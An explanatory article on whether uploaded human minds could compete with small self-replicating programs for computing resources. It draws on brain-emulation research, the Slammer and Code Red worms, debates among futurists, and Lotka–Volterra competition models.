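# Could Uploaded Human Minds Survive Among Small Self-Replicating Programs?

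## What are uploads and self-replicating programs, and how could they compete?

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a human mind from a brain to a computer. The resulting upload, also called a brain emulation or "em", would be a program that emulates a particular person's brain. A self-replicating program is code that makes and runs copies of itself. Uploads don't exist yet, but self-replicating programs do, including computer viruses and the small evolving programs that researchers keep in experiments. Uploads on networked machines would need the same processors and memory as self-replicating programs, which would be far smaller and could copy themselves far faster. The main questions are whether uploads could survive this competition and whether the surviving minds would still be human in character. Attempts to answer them draw mostly on evolutionary biology and artificial life,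 the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial media.

### How a brain would become a program

The usual plan for uploading a mind is to scan the brain, build a model from the scan, and run the model. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes a version that destroys the brain, in which technicians freeze it and record its neurons and their connections layer by layer. Laboratories that map animal brains today fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and image each section under an electron microscope. Software traces every nerve fibre from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram detailed enough to show the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. A modeller then gives each neuron an equation for its response to incoming signals, using numbers from recordings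 of living brains where available. Running the model means computing all these equations together at each moment, with a robotic or virtual body to supply sensations and carry out movements.

An emulation has to meet a stricter standard than a simulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. The arguments about how human minds would fare in a computer depend on the brain's evolved organisation, which only an emulation would reproduce.

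No one has emulated a human brain. The largest piece imaged finely enough to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007% of the whole. Software identified some 16,000 cells in it, and people had fully checked 104 when the data came out. Imaging an entire human brain within ten years would take roughly 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. Recording a brain's activity is harder still. Researchers have never recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that this will never be possible in a human brain. A modeller would therefore have to infer what human neurons do from their shape, chemistry and connections, which is an unsolved problem even in small animals.

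Computers have run networks as large as a human brain. One project simulated 86 billion neurons on a cluster of 14,012 graphics processors, taking between about three and five days to compute an hour of brain activity. But its wiring was a statistical estimate from medical scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres across. Zanichelli and colleagues class runs of this kind as feasibility studies. They show what the hardware can handle, but they don't reproduce any actual person's synapses.

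Work on the fruit fly, which has 139,255 neurons, is much further along. In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, announced that it had uploaded one, and showed a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), by the company's chief executive, lists four ingredients: the graph of connections, connection strengths set by the number of synapses, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple equation in which a neuron accumulates input, leaks some of it away and fires at a threshold. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, points out that only the connections and synapse counts were measured. Another model predicted the signalling chemicals, and every neuron got the same threshold and timing because nobody can measure these cell by cell. The underlying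 brain model had predicted which neurons would make a fly extend its proboscis to feed. When experimenters switched those neurons on in living flies, some of the predictions held and others failed.

The video is weaker evidence than it looks. Two weeks after the announcement, other researchers showed that a network built on a nematode worm's connectome could also drive a virtual fly's body, as The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* recounts. If a worm's wiring can do this, lifelike movement on a screen is little evidence that the fly's own wiring produced it. Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly a work in progress. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded to the episode by calling for careful definitions and agreed tests of success.

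Researchers in the field expect emulations of small animals sooner than emulations of humans. In May 2026 the Allen Institute in Seattle, one of whose investigators co-wrote the 2025 report, forecast full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish in three to eight years, and of a human brain in "a few decades". *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?*, a University of Warwick announcement of a 2026 review, attributes the difficulty to measurement as much as to computing power, since mapping every synapse in a human brain is far beyond present means. Nobody has seen an upload run, so any argument about uploads in a network has to rely on what people know about brains and other programs.

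### Viruses, worms and digital organisms

Self-replicating programs differ in what they need from their surroundings. A computer virus inserts itself into another program or file and copies itself only when someone runs or opens that host. A worm is a complete program that runs by itself and sends copies across a network to other machines, often through a security flaw. A digital organism lives inside an experimental system, such as Tierra or Avida, where its copies mutate and compete. People write the viruses and worms found on the open network, and the copies are normally identical or differ only in changes that help them avoid detection. Digital organisms usually descend from a program that a person wrote too, but after enough generations much of their code comes from mutation.

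The idea of self-replicating programs is about as old as the computer. *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s began to work out how a machine could reproduce itself, withstand some kinds of mutation and pass the mutations on. He died in 1957, before the design was implemented. Between 1953 and 1956, Nils Aall Barricelli, working in von Neumann's group at Princeton, ran a simpler scheme in which each cell in a row kept or changed its state according to the states of certain neighbours. Groups of states formed that copied themselves as units and exchanged material with one another. Some became parasites, which copy themselves by using another replicator's machinery or resources and harm it in the process. In Barricelli's later experiments, when two patterns competed to reproduce into the same space, the computer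 translated each into a strategy for a simple game, and the winner reproduced.

### What selection needs

Darwin's argument requires that members of a population differ (variation), that copies resemble their originals (inheritance), and that some heritable differences affect how many copies their bearers leave (differential reproduction). Taylor and colleagues observe that the argument seems to apply to any entities that meet these conditions, whether or not they have cells or genes. Selection is the change in the population that follows when some heritable variants leave more copies than others. A variant's fitness is the expected number of lasting copies it leaves in a given environment. A worm that makes a million copies has low fitness if a security program deletes them all within an hour.

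Computers copy files almost perfectly, so ordinary software has reliable inheritance but little variation. A worm's copies would differ only if a programmer released altered versions, the code rewrote itself, or errors occurred, and most random errors in ordinary code stop it from working.

Uploads would have no such shortage, because they would learn. Two copies started from the same file would have different experiences and become different, and any further copy would start with everything its predecessor had learned, unlike a human child. People could also create variation on purpose by editing uploads, and select which versions to keep. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, imagines a digital mind that makes thousands of altered copies of itself, tests them over long periods and deletes those whose alterations did harm or no good.

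The reasons some variants leave more copies than others would also differ between worms and uploads. A worm leaves more copies if it reaches more machines or stays hidden on them for longer. How often an upload is copied might depend on its own wishes, its owner, customers or the law. Suppose that firms renting uploads copied patient bookkeepers more often than restless ones. Patience would then become more common among uploads, even if no upload cared about reproducing and no firm intended to change human nature.

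### What there is to compete for

Programs compete when they need the same scarce resources, even if they never attack one another. Time that a processor core spends on one program is unavailable to the others. Programs also take up memory while they run, and their stored copies take up space. Bandwidth, the rate at which a connection carries data, limits how fast a copy can reach a new machine, and a larger program uses more of it per copy. To keep any program running, someone also has to provide electricity and cooling for the hardware, and repair and replace it.

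According to Sotala, hardware limits a population of digital minds much as food and medicine limit a human one. A mind could buy its hardware or steal it. For minds that buy, he follows the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that another copy is worth making as long as it earns more than it costs to maintain. Copying may therefore continue until the wage a copy can earn has fallen to the cost of maintaining its hardware. An upload earning that wage would have nothing to spare, so a rise in the price of computing, or a cheaper program that does the same job, would leave it unable to pay for its hardware.

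Stealing computing power looks less promising for an upload, because it needs so much. Sotala estimates that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself if it hijacked as many computers as the best malware writers of his day and each computer were a hundred times more powerful than theirs. He assumes that each copy needs 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. The lowest figure he quotes for an upload is 10<sup>18</sup>, so all the stolen machines together could not run one upload in real time. Small programs need much less computing power. A worm uses electricity that the machine's owner pays for, and it lasts until the owner finds it.

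### Designed or evolved?

An upload would be designed only in a limited sense. Its organisation would come from evolution among creatures with bodies, which had to find food, avoid injury and raise children. Sotala notes that the brain's way of working suits the constraints of biology, and that something very different might run efficiently on a computer. Engineers would transfer the brain's organisation to hardware they chose, in surroundings they made. When first started, the upload would have no ancestors that had lived as programs, so selection would not have adapted it to a network.

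Like a new upload, a newly written worm has no ancestors that copied themselves on computers, but its author built it solely for networks. An upload differs more sharply from a digital organism that has evolved for ten thousand generations, because all of that organism's ancestors copied themselves in the same medium. Uploads would start to acquire such a history through selection once they differed and some left more copies than others.

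### Three meanings of "survive"

The survival of uploads may mean only that some copies keep running somewhere. It may mean that a lineage (an original and all the copies descended from it) keeps a share of the network's processing time, memory and other resources. Or it may mean that an uploaded mind keeps the values, emotions, habits and ways of thinking that make it human-like.

One of these can hold without the others. A charity might run one unaltered upload on a protected machine for centuries while other programs took over every other computer in the world. Copies would still be running and the mind's character would be intact, but the lineage would have almost none of the resources. Or a lineage might come to hold half of all computers after its members had edited out boredom, affection and grief and replaced most of their own faculties with bought software. An ecologist counting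 copies would call that a success, though the original person's friends might not recognise any of the members.

An upload can keep its character only if the scan and the model captured it, and there is no agreed test for that. Scientists have no consensus on what a "good enough" emulation would be, according to Brown, a researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute. Brown fears that people could give up their health or agency for a digital model that is not really them. Philosophers also use "survive" to ask whether an upload would be the same person as the original. Chalmers leans towards yes, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate before a procedure that destroyed his brain. Whether uploads would be conscious is also an open question, and whether they succeed in leaving copies does not settle it.

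## Why might a human mind be badly suited to life in a network?

An upload would bring into the network abilities and needs that evolved for life in a body. The programs around it might contain little besides the instructions for copying themselves. One argument that uploads would lose to such programs has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A mind's traits suit the environment in which its ancestors evolved.
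2. A computer network is a very different environment.
3. In a network, small programs that copy themselves quickly leave the most copies.
4. Processing time, memory and bandwidth are limited, and any program that reaches a machine can use them.
5. Uploads will therefore lose these resources to smaller programs, or keep them only by giving up traits that make them human.

The argument combines two separate objections to uploads, that human minds evolved for a different life and that they are too big. A large AI designed for networks would be well suited to them, but it would still lose to a computer worm if small size and fast copying alone decide what survives. An upload poorly suited to networks could survive for as long as someone paid to run it.

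The first premise is ordinary evolutionary biology, but it doesn't follow that a mind will do badly outside the environment it evolved in. European rabbits had no ancestors in Australia, but they overran much of the country after settlers released them there. Humans evolved without writing, money or cities and now live with all of them, because they learn and rebuild their surroundings to suit themselves. To show that uploads would fit badly in a network, one would have to find particular traits that use computing time there without bringing in any resources, and hunger might be one. That would take evidence about which parts of a brain an emulation could do without.

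How different a network is from a human's usual surroundings depends partly on how well software could supply a body and a place to live. It also depends on what a program must do to keep running there, and how well a human mind could do it.

The claim that small, fast copiers leave the most copies is the easiest to test. Researchers can put long and short self-copying programs into one experimental system and count the descendants of each. Ecologists have long made similar comparisons between small, fast-breeding animals and large, slow-breeding ones.

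Whether any program can use a network's resources depends on how people run the computers. A program normally needs an account, the owner's consent or a security flaw to start on someone else's machine. The relevant evidence is therefore how often worms get in, how long they last, and who pays for the processors. If owners controlled access perfectly, a program could not spread without permission, no matter how fast it copied itself, and the argument would fail even if its other premises were true.

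The conclusion also assumes, though the list omits it, that affection, play or other traits people care about take up computing time. Otherwise, uploads might save time by dropping only what nobody would miss, such as the control of digestion, and would keep their character. Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* warns that as technology loosens the constraints on people's minds, they will find it increasingly tempting to shed the traits they care about.

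The parts of this argument appear in essays and mailing-list messages from the 1990s and early 2000s that were mostly about other topics.

### An animal without a brain

Fernhout (2008) wrote the essay *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?* around 1992, as a graduate student in ecology and evolution, and posted it online sixteen years later. In 1986 he had spent nine months at the Carnegie Mellon laboratory of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who was then writing *Mind Children*, a speculative book about the future of humans and machines. A researcher there told him that intelligent space-faring robots would replace humans within about fifty years, and that this was a good thing. Fernhout wondered for six years whether more intelligent beings make less intelligent ones obsolete.

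Fernhout argues that "intelligence is not adaptiveness", and his example is the hydra, a freshwater animal about five millimetres long. It has two layers of cells, a simple net of nerves and no brain, and it has existed for at least tens of millions of years. It is small enough to reproduce quickly when there is food, and it can shrink when there is none. Its nerve net takes little energy to maintain and can manage feeding, which involves stinging water fleas with its tentacles and pushing them into its mouth. Fernhout suggests that a big brain might even handicap a hydra by making it harder to reproduce.

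The hydra's survival shows that an organism can last without intelligence, but not that unintelligent organisms displace intelligent ones. Hydra and people have both survived largely because they occupy different niches, meaning that they depend on different resources and conditions. Fernhout relies on this when he predicts that hydra will still exist in a hundred million years. He argues that exterminating them would take great effort, and that intelligent machines would have little reason to do it and probably more interesting things to do. He is less sure about people, because their needs might overlap more with those of the machines.

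Even so, he expects people to survive. In the worst case he can imagine, set in the year 10,000, humans live in a vast machine civilisation as cockroaches live in cities. The machines sometimes keep human numbers down, because people disrupt things by accident, as rats do when they gnaw through telephone cables, but they usually don't bother. In the best case, people build self-replicating space habitats designed to preserve human and other life. Some machines abandon their purpose and reproduce for their own sake. People fail to exterminate them, and the two sides compromise.

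These forecasts concern people with ordinary bodies. When Fernhout posted the essay, he remarked that it had considered only unaugmented humans and stand-alone machine intelligence, and that thinking of a continuum between them might lead to different ideas. His reasoning about niches is less reassuring when applied to uploads, because a person can live on land that the machines don't want, but an upload needs a processor, and so does a self-replicating program. The resources a brain uses would also matter more. An animal's brain is one organ among many, and it helps to find the food that sustains it. For an upload, the emulated brain could account for most of the resources needed to keep it running, and the upload would have to earn them or have someone else provide them.

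Uploads might also stop thinking and feeling like humans. Fernhout writes that machine descendants would not think or feel like people, if only because they would face different problems of survival. An upload would start with human feelings but face a program's problems, such as the price of electricity or an intruder in its memory. If some uploads handled these problems better than others and left more copies, later generations could come to resemble the machine descendants he describes. He offers his prediction as an ecologist and has no experiment to support it.

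He had some experience with simple replicators. In 1988 he presented a simulation of self-replicating, self-repairing robots that were "not very intelligent yet very vicious", and he told the audience how much harder it would be to make cooperative ones. An Army representative patted him on the back and told him to keep up the good work, and soon afterwards he stopped working on the code. The simulation illustrates that a replicator needs very little intelligence to do harm, although a single simulation, described from memory, can't establish how real programs would behave.

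Fernhout also worried that intelligent machines might exterminate humanity and soon die out for some unexpected reason, or that tiny self-copying machines might cover everything and then disappear. In a network, a program could likewise crowd out every upload and then crash the machines it depended on. Its fitness would be low, but the uploads would still be lost unless someone had kept backups.

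By 2008 he had also written critiques of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author who was then the best-known advocate of copying human minds into machines. In the thread under the essay, he complained that most of the futurist writing he had seen, which he admitted was not much, lacked a basic understanding of ecology and evolution.

### Filmed plays and thinking robots

Kurzweil proposed scanning a brain in full detail and re-creating it in a computer with enough capacity. *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy* (Ray, 2002), by the zoologist who built the Tierra system of digital organisms, argues that this cannot work and that it would fail to take advantage of the digital medium. Only the second objection supports the claim that uploads would be badly suited to a network, because if brains cannot be copied into computers, there will be no uploads to be outcompeted.

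Ray thinks the brain can't be copied because it is a chemical organ. Its signals range from tiny packets of neurotransmitter, delivered to precise points, to hormones in the blood and nitric oxide gas that diffuses between cells. A copy can't leave out the parts that keep the cells alive, because those parts also carry signals. A neuron's membrane holds the cell together, and the cell's signals travel along it. The circulation feeds the brain and also delivers hormones that affect how it processes information. A metal copy, he says, would be an intricate moving sculpture whose function had nothing to do with a brain's. To get the same function, engineers would have to work out what each biological part does and invent an electronic equivalent. That would require the deep understanding that Kurzweil hoped to do without.

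This objection is strongest against a physical replica. Ray takes Kurzweil to mean a replica of this kind, though he notes that the passage he is criticising could also describe a software simulation. A simulation needs an equation for what serotonin does to each cell, not a silicon equivalent of serotonin, and the equation must be accurate enough that the whole network behaves as the brain would.

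Kurzweil (2000), writing in the magazine *Partisan Review*, thought engineers could copy a brain if they understood its local processes, but not necessarily how the whole works. He wrote that a copy of his own brain made in 2035 would, after some refinement, act as if it were Ray Kurzweil. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to another critic, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he says that computers had already emulated single neurons and substantial clusters of them in great detail. He asks where the method would stop working between a cluster and a whole brain.

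The mixed results from the fruit fly model leave Kurzweil's claim unproven, because modellers still lack measurements of the local processes that he said engineers must understand. The results also don't support Ray's stronger claim that no computer could ever do the job.

Ray's other objection is that copying a human mind into a computer would be unimaginative, because it would use a new medium to reproduce something from an old one. When cinema was new, he writes, people filmed stage plays because they didn't yet understand what the medium could do. He saw the same mistake in the virtual worlds of the 1990s. In one of them, visitors walked down a street to a record shop, opened the door and found racks of CDs and an escalator, although a program can move a visitor anywhere at once. He thought online shops such as Amazon used the medium better, because their customers don't have to care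 where anything is.

Ray adds a thought experiment to show how hard it is to imagine anything beyond what one knows. In it, we are all robots with metal bodies and silicon brains who have never heard of carbon-based life. One robot brings a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen, water and dissolved minerals to a meeting about AI and asks whether anyone could build a computer from it. The engineers might suggest switches made of single molecules, or something like DNA. They would never think of neurons, which are enormous compared with the molecules in the flask, let alone brains that need blood, digestion, limbs and a community of other organisms to feed them. Ray believes that people are in the same position when they try to imagine what intelligence in a computer would be like.

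Ray guesses that a mind native to the network would be alien. Ray (1996) had already described a digital creature that can send itself anywhere on the planet in milliseconds, or be spread across the planet all at once. It senses flows of data directly, as people see and hear, and its pleasures and pains have nothing in common with ours. In the 2002 chapter, he suggests using evolution to find such minds, in reserves for digital organisms that run on spare computing time.

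An upload in such a world would be at a disadvantage to minds that evolved there, because it would read data through simulated eyes and might have to wait while a simulated hand turned a page. Ray expects an evolved digital intelligence to complement human abilities without duplicating them, which suggests a different niche, and he does not say that native minds would drive uploads out. He is also unsure that such an intelligence will ever appear. The digital organisms of his day contained at most several thousand bits of genetic information, and he allows that evolution in computers might turn out ten orders of magnitude less powerful than evolution on Earth. Even if no digital intelligence evolves, uploads could still be at risk, since a program can take over a processor without being intelligent.

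Kurzweil, however, expects machines to have bodies too, some physical and some virtual, in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), written for a bet about when a machine will be able to pass as human. In *The Human Machine Merger* (2001), a talk, he told computer-graphics specialists that they could create a more interesting world than the natural one. An upload's surroundings could therefore closely imitate a house and garden or depart from the laws of physics. The mind could start somewhere familiar and try new senses when it was ready.

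Such a virtual world would address much of what Ray found wrong with putting a human mind in a computer. It does less to answer the argument from competition, because the world an upload experiences is separate from the conditions that keep it running. The upload might sit in a convincing garden while a worm spreads through the machines that compute both the garden and the upload. Someone would still have to defend those machines and pay for them, and a richer virtual world would cost more to run.

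### Would there be anyone to compete with?

All of this assumes a network full of programs with different interests, none of them in charge. Eugene Leitl and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about that assumption in late 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology. Leitl expected evolution to continue after the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which minds far beyond the human level transform the world. Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, disagreed.

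According to Yudkowsky's summary of his opponent's views, Leitl assumed there would be many entities with conflicting goals, some of which might try to destroy or consume others. Leitl also thought that evolution is usually the best way to make something robust and efficient, and that designed things are fragile because one broken part can make the whole system fail. Yudkowsky replied that human designs are fragile because humans think slowly and attend to one thing at a time. He argued that a superintelligence would have neither limitation and could "walk all over evolution".

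Another reason he expected no competition was that he believed there were objectively correct goals and that sufficiently intelligent minds would converge on them, leaving nothing to fight over. He later abandoned this belief. His other suggestion, which doesn't depend on morality, was that one course of action might be so much better than the alternatives that every superintelligence would take it, such as expanding in all directions at the speed of light or diving into a black hole. If they all behaved the same way, none would leave more copies than another because of its behavior, so selection would have no differences to act on.

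A singleton, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. When Yudkowsky said he was not sure that evolution and singletons were compatible, Leitl answered, "The worse for the singletons, then." He pointed out that people are intelligent and still do not control bacteria, viruses, flies or cockroaches, and asked why a virtual ecology should be any easier to control. A civilisation of identical copies would also be unstable, since one altered part could spread through it quickly. A million copies of one upload would be vulnerable in the same way, because an attack that worked on one would work on all of them.

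Yudkowsky accepted that errors would occur but thought them easy to contain. He claimed that the maximum complexity of an attacker produced by mutation grows only as the logarithm of the available computing power, so defences need not grow any faster. His message contains no derivation, but a simple case illustrates the idea. There are 2<sup>n</sup> different strings of n bits, so random guessing takes about 2<sup>n</sup> tries to find a particular one. N tries are therefore enough to find a particular string of about log<sub>2</sub> N bits. For 10<sup>30</sup> tries that is roughly 100 bits, and doubling the computing power adds one bit.

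The calculation works only for errors that start afresh each time, not for errors that build on one another. If a program with ten useful bits leaves more copies than a program with nine, there will soon be many programs with ten, and each is a fresh chance of getting an eleventh, so the number of tries needed no longer doubles with every bit. Leitl was worried about evolution, in which improvements accumulate this way, so the logarithm does not resolve his concern. Yudkowsky also made an exception for deliberate attack, which he did not expect, but people do write worms and viruses on purpose on today's networks.

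If Yudkowsky was right that one power would end up in control, the speed at which programs copy themselves would matter much less to the survival of uploads. Uploads would last if that power wanted them to, and it could delete them however well they competed. The argument from competition applies to a world that still has many independent parties, or to the time before one of them takes control.

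Leitl returned to the subject a year later, after Hal Finney, another member of the list, mentioned Eric Drexler and Mark Miller's work on agoric systems, in which programs buy and sell computing resources. In *Re: Uploaded memories*, Leitl (1999) thought it premature to infer from this work what an ecology of minds would be like. Information can copy itself much faster than anyone can build the hardware it runs on, and he expected this gap to cause conflict early on. He wrote that there would be predation, "Lots of it," as well as cooperation.

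The gap he describes is between software and hardware, and it would exist even if every program were the same size. Uploads alone could cause the shortage by copying themselves faster than factories could make processors. His remark therefore supports the premise that resources will be limited, but it isn't evidence about whether small programs beat large ones. He also didn't claim to know how the struggle would end. He thought "a rich ecology" was the best available metaphor for what would follow, but that it might still be a pale one.

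## Does copying faster mean winning?

Small programs could copy themselves far faster than uploads, but the uploads would lose for that reason only if the faster copier also ended up with the resources both need. Ecologists have studied such contests for about a century, and in their simplest models copying speed often doesn't affect who wins.

### How big an upload would be

The usual estimates come from a roadmap for brain emulation that Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, wrote with Nick Bostrom in 2008. Citing it, Sotala gives a likely range of 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second for running an upload in real time. The range is wide because nobody knows how much of a brain's detail an emulation has to include. The roadmap gives separate figures for each level of detail, and four of them appear below with the time one copy would take to cross a 10-gigabit-per-second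 link.

| What the emulation models | Storage | Operations per second | Time to send one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 50 terabytes | 10<sup>15</sup> | 11 hours |
| Single neurons that fire in spikes | 8,000 terabytes | 10<sup>18</sup> | 74 days |
| Electrical activity along each neuron's branches | 10,000 terabytes | 10<sup>22</sup> | 93 days |
| The chemistry inside each branch as well | 1 million terabytes | 10<sup>25</sup> | 25 years |

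Suppose an upload takes up 100 terabytes, which allows one byte for each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. This is a low estimate, because the roadmap assumes ten times as many synapses and eight bytes for each, four of which record where the connection goes. A hundred terabytes is 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, so copying the upload at 10<sup>10</sup> bits per second takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. Copying a 400-byte program, which is 3,200 bits, takes about a third of a microsecond. The link could carry 250 billion copies of the program in the time it takes to carry one upload.

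In a 1998 mailing-list exchange, Sandberg joked that an upload could always escape by sending itself over the net to another computer. Leitl replied that this would need bundles of optical fibre. Sending 100 terabytes over a 56-kilobit modem of the time would have taken about 450 years.

An upload might not have to send a full copy of itself each time. If the destination already held last week's version, the sender could send only the changes, as backup software does. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986, from memory experiments, that people learn about two bits per second while awake, or about 14 kilobytes a day. But recording the physical changes behind a day's memories would probably take much more data, and nobody knows how to separate what a person has learned from the wiring that stores it.

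After the transfer, the copy also has to run. El Capitan, a supercomputer completed in 2024, performs about 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second and draws about 30 megawatts. At that efficiency, an upload at the bottom of Sotala's range would need about 17 megawatts, which would cost $1,700 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Chips built for AI use perhaps a twentieth of the energy per operation, but they work at lower numerical precision, which an emulation may or may not tolerate.

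The figure could also be far higher. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) says he once used 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second to be on the safe side. At El Capitan's efficiency, even the lower number would need 170 gigawatts. He also warns that calculating energy use from an assumed number of operations can give "any answer you want". Some researchers prefer to measure how many links in a network a machine can follow per second. They suggest about 10<sup>14</sup> for a human brain, which Sandberg expected some computers to reach soon.

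Better software might reduce the computation an upload needs. Most simulations update every neuron and synapse about ten thousand times a second, whether or not anything has happened there. Updating them only when a spike arrives could cut the computation a hundredfold or more, though the reduction is smaller in a densely connected network with many spikes. The models that need the least computation leave out the slow changes in synapses that store long-term memories. An upload running on one of them would be easier to host but could not form new long-term memories.

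### The Slammer worm

How fast a worm spreads depends on how long it takes to find machines that will run it, as well as how long it takes to send each copy. The best measurements of this search time come from Slammer, also called Sapphire, which began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, tracked it by recording the packets that arrived at blocks of mostly unused Internet addresses. Because the worm chose its targets at random, they could work out how many packets it was sending in total from the number that reached these blocks.

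The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long and, with its addressing information, fitted into a single 404-byte packet. The packet exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software that Microsoft had already patched. An unpatched machine that received the packet ran the worm, which sent the same packet to random addresses as fast as the connection allowed. Earlier worms waited for a reply from each target before sending themselves, but Slammer didn't need one.

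Simple arithmetic gives roughly the speed at which the Slammer worm spread. There were about 4.3 billion possible Internet addresses, and at least 75,000 belonged to vulnerable machines, so about one random packet in 57,000 reached one. In the early phase, an average copy sent some 4,000 packets a second. At that rate, each copy would infect a new machine about every 14 seconds, and the number of copies would double about every 10 seconds. Moore and colleagues measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take one. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

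On a 100-megabit connection, a copy of Slammer took 32 microseconds to send, but the worm's population took 8.5 seconds to double because nearly every packet went somewhere the worm could not run. If each new copy of an upload had a machine ready and a 10-gigabit link to it, the upload population would double in 22 hours. The worm's population would therefore double about 9,400 times as fast, far less than 250 billion times.

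Uploads could copy themselves far faster than humans reproduce. Sotala points out that a child takes nine months to gestate and two or three decades to become productive, and that raising one in the United States costs more than $200,000. Sixteen doublings would turn one upload into 65,536 in about 15 days. But an upload population would run out of hardware long before its copying speed held it back. Even if each upload needed only 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, 65,536 of them would need about 38,000 computers as powerful as El Capitan.

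*Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), a journal article by the same team, reports that Slammer's growth slowed after about three minutes, as its copies sent more than 55 million packets a second and competed for bandwidth. Slammer carried no code designed to do damage, but it crowded out other traffic. Bank of America lost part of its cash-machine network, and data-entry terminals failed at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. A worm could likewise cut an upload off from its customers, or disconnect the machines running the upload from one another, without attacking the upload directly. The article recommends that critical networks divide their capacity fairly among machines, so that a few cannot take all of it.

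Many network operators began to block Slammer's packets within an hour, which freed bandwidth but came too late to limit the spread. According to APNIC's retrospective *Slammer* (2023), owners took infected machines offline and many large networks added temporary filters, although they generally refused to act as firewalls for their customers. The worm existed only in a machine's working memory (SANS, *"New" slammer and BHO's*), so a restart removed it, though an unpatched machine could be infected again.

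Slammer then declined for years. Ullrich (2016), in *Take Back Wednesday?*, counted about 50 addresses a day still probing the port it used, down from 20,000 to 30,000 a day in 2003 and 2004. Shortt (2011), in *Port 1434*, noticed traffic falling sharply on 9 and 10 March 2011 but could only speculate about the cause. The worm was still 376 bytes long and could still send itself in microseconds, but its population had fallen by a factor of about 500 because fewer machines remained that would run it.

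Code Red, a 2001 worm, spread more slowly than Slammer but reached more machines. It was about ten times Slammer's size, and its infections took 37 minutes to double. It infected more than 359,000 machines, several times the number that Moore and colleagues counted for Slammer, because more machines had the flaw it exploited.

### Who wins when the network is full?

Ecologists describe competition between two species with a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s:

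dN<sub>1</sub>/dt = r<sub>1</sub>N<sub>1</sub>(1 − (N<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>12</sub>N<sub>2</sub>)/K<sub>1</sub>)

dN<sub>2</sub>/dt = r<sub>2</sub>N<sub>2</sub>(1 − (N<sub>2</sub> + a<sub>21</sub>N<sub>1</sub>)/K<sub>2</sub>)

N is a population's size, and r is the rate at which each member multiplies without crowding. K, the carrying capacity, is the population the environment could support without the other species. The coefficient a<sub>12</sub> measures how much one member of species 2 holds back species 1, compared with one more member of species 1. LibreTexts' *Lotka Volterra formulation* gives the example of a<sub>12</sub> = 2, where each competitor does as much harm as two members of species 1. If a<sub>12</sub> = 1/2, each competitor does half as much harm as a member of species 1.

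When species 2 has filled an environment and species 1 is just arriving, N<sub>2</sub> equals K<sub>2</sub> and N<sub>1</sub> is close to zero. Each member of species 1 then multiplies at the rate r<sub>1</sub>(1 − a<sub>12</sub>K<sub>2</sub>/K<sub>1</sub>), which is positive only if K<sub>1</sub> is greater than a<sub>12</sub>K<sub>2</sub>. The growth rate r<sub>1</sub> affects how quickly the newcomers increase or die out, but not which of these happens. Likewise, species 2 can get in only if K<sub>2</sub> is greater than a<sub>21</sub>K<sub>1</sub>. If both conditions hold, each species recovers whenever it becomes rare, and the two coexist stably. If only one holds, the species that satisfies it replaces the other.

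Suppose species 1 is uploads and species 2 is small programs, and measure both populations by the processors they occupy. Let the network support 80 processors' worth of uploads or 100 of small programs, and let both coefficients be 1/2 because the two mostly use different machines. Uploads can spread in a network full of small programs because 80 is more than half of 100, and small programs can spread in a network full of uploads because 100 is more than half of 80. The populations settle at 40 processors for the uploads and 80 for the small programs. They would settle at the same numbers if the small programs copied themselves a million times faster.

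Now suppose the small programs move onto the uploads' machines and a<sub>12</sub> rises to 0.9. Uploads can no longer get in, because 80 is less than 90, and they disappear no matter how fast they copy themselves.

Copying speed can decide the winner when neither species can invade once the other is established. In the example, this happens if both coefficients are 1.5, perhaps because the uploads run software that deletes intruders and the small programs clog every connection they use. Each species then suffers more from the other than from its own kind, so whichever arrives first can exclude the newcomer (Grainger et al., 2019). If both start at low numbers in an empty network, the faster copier may fill it before the slower one has spread far. But if the network is already full of well-defended uploads, the small programs fail however fast they copy themselves.

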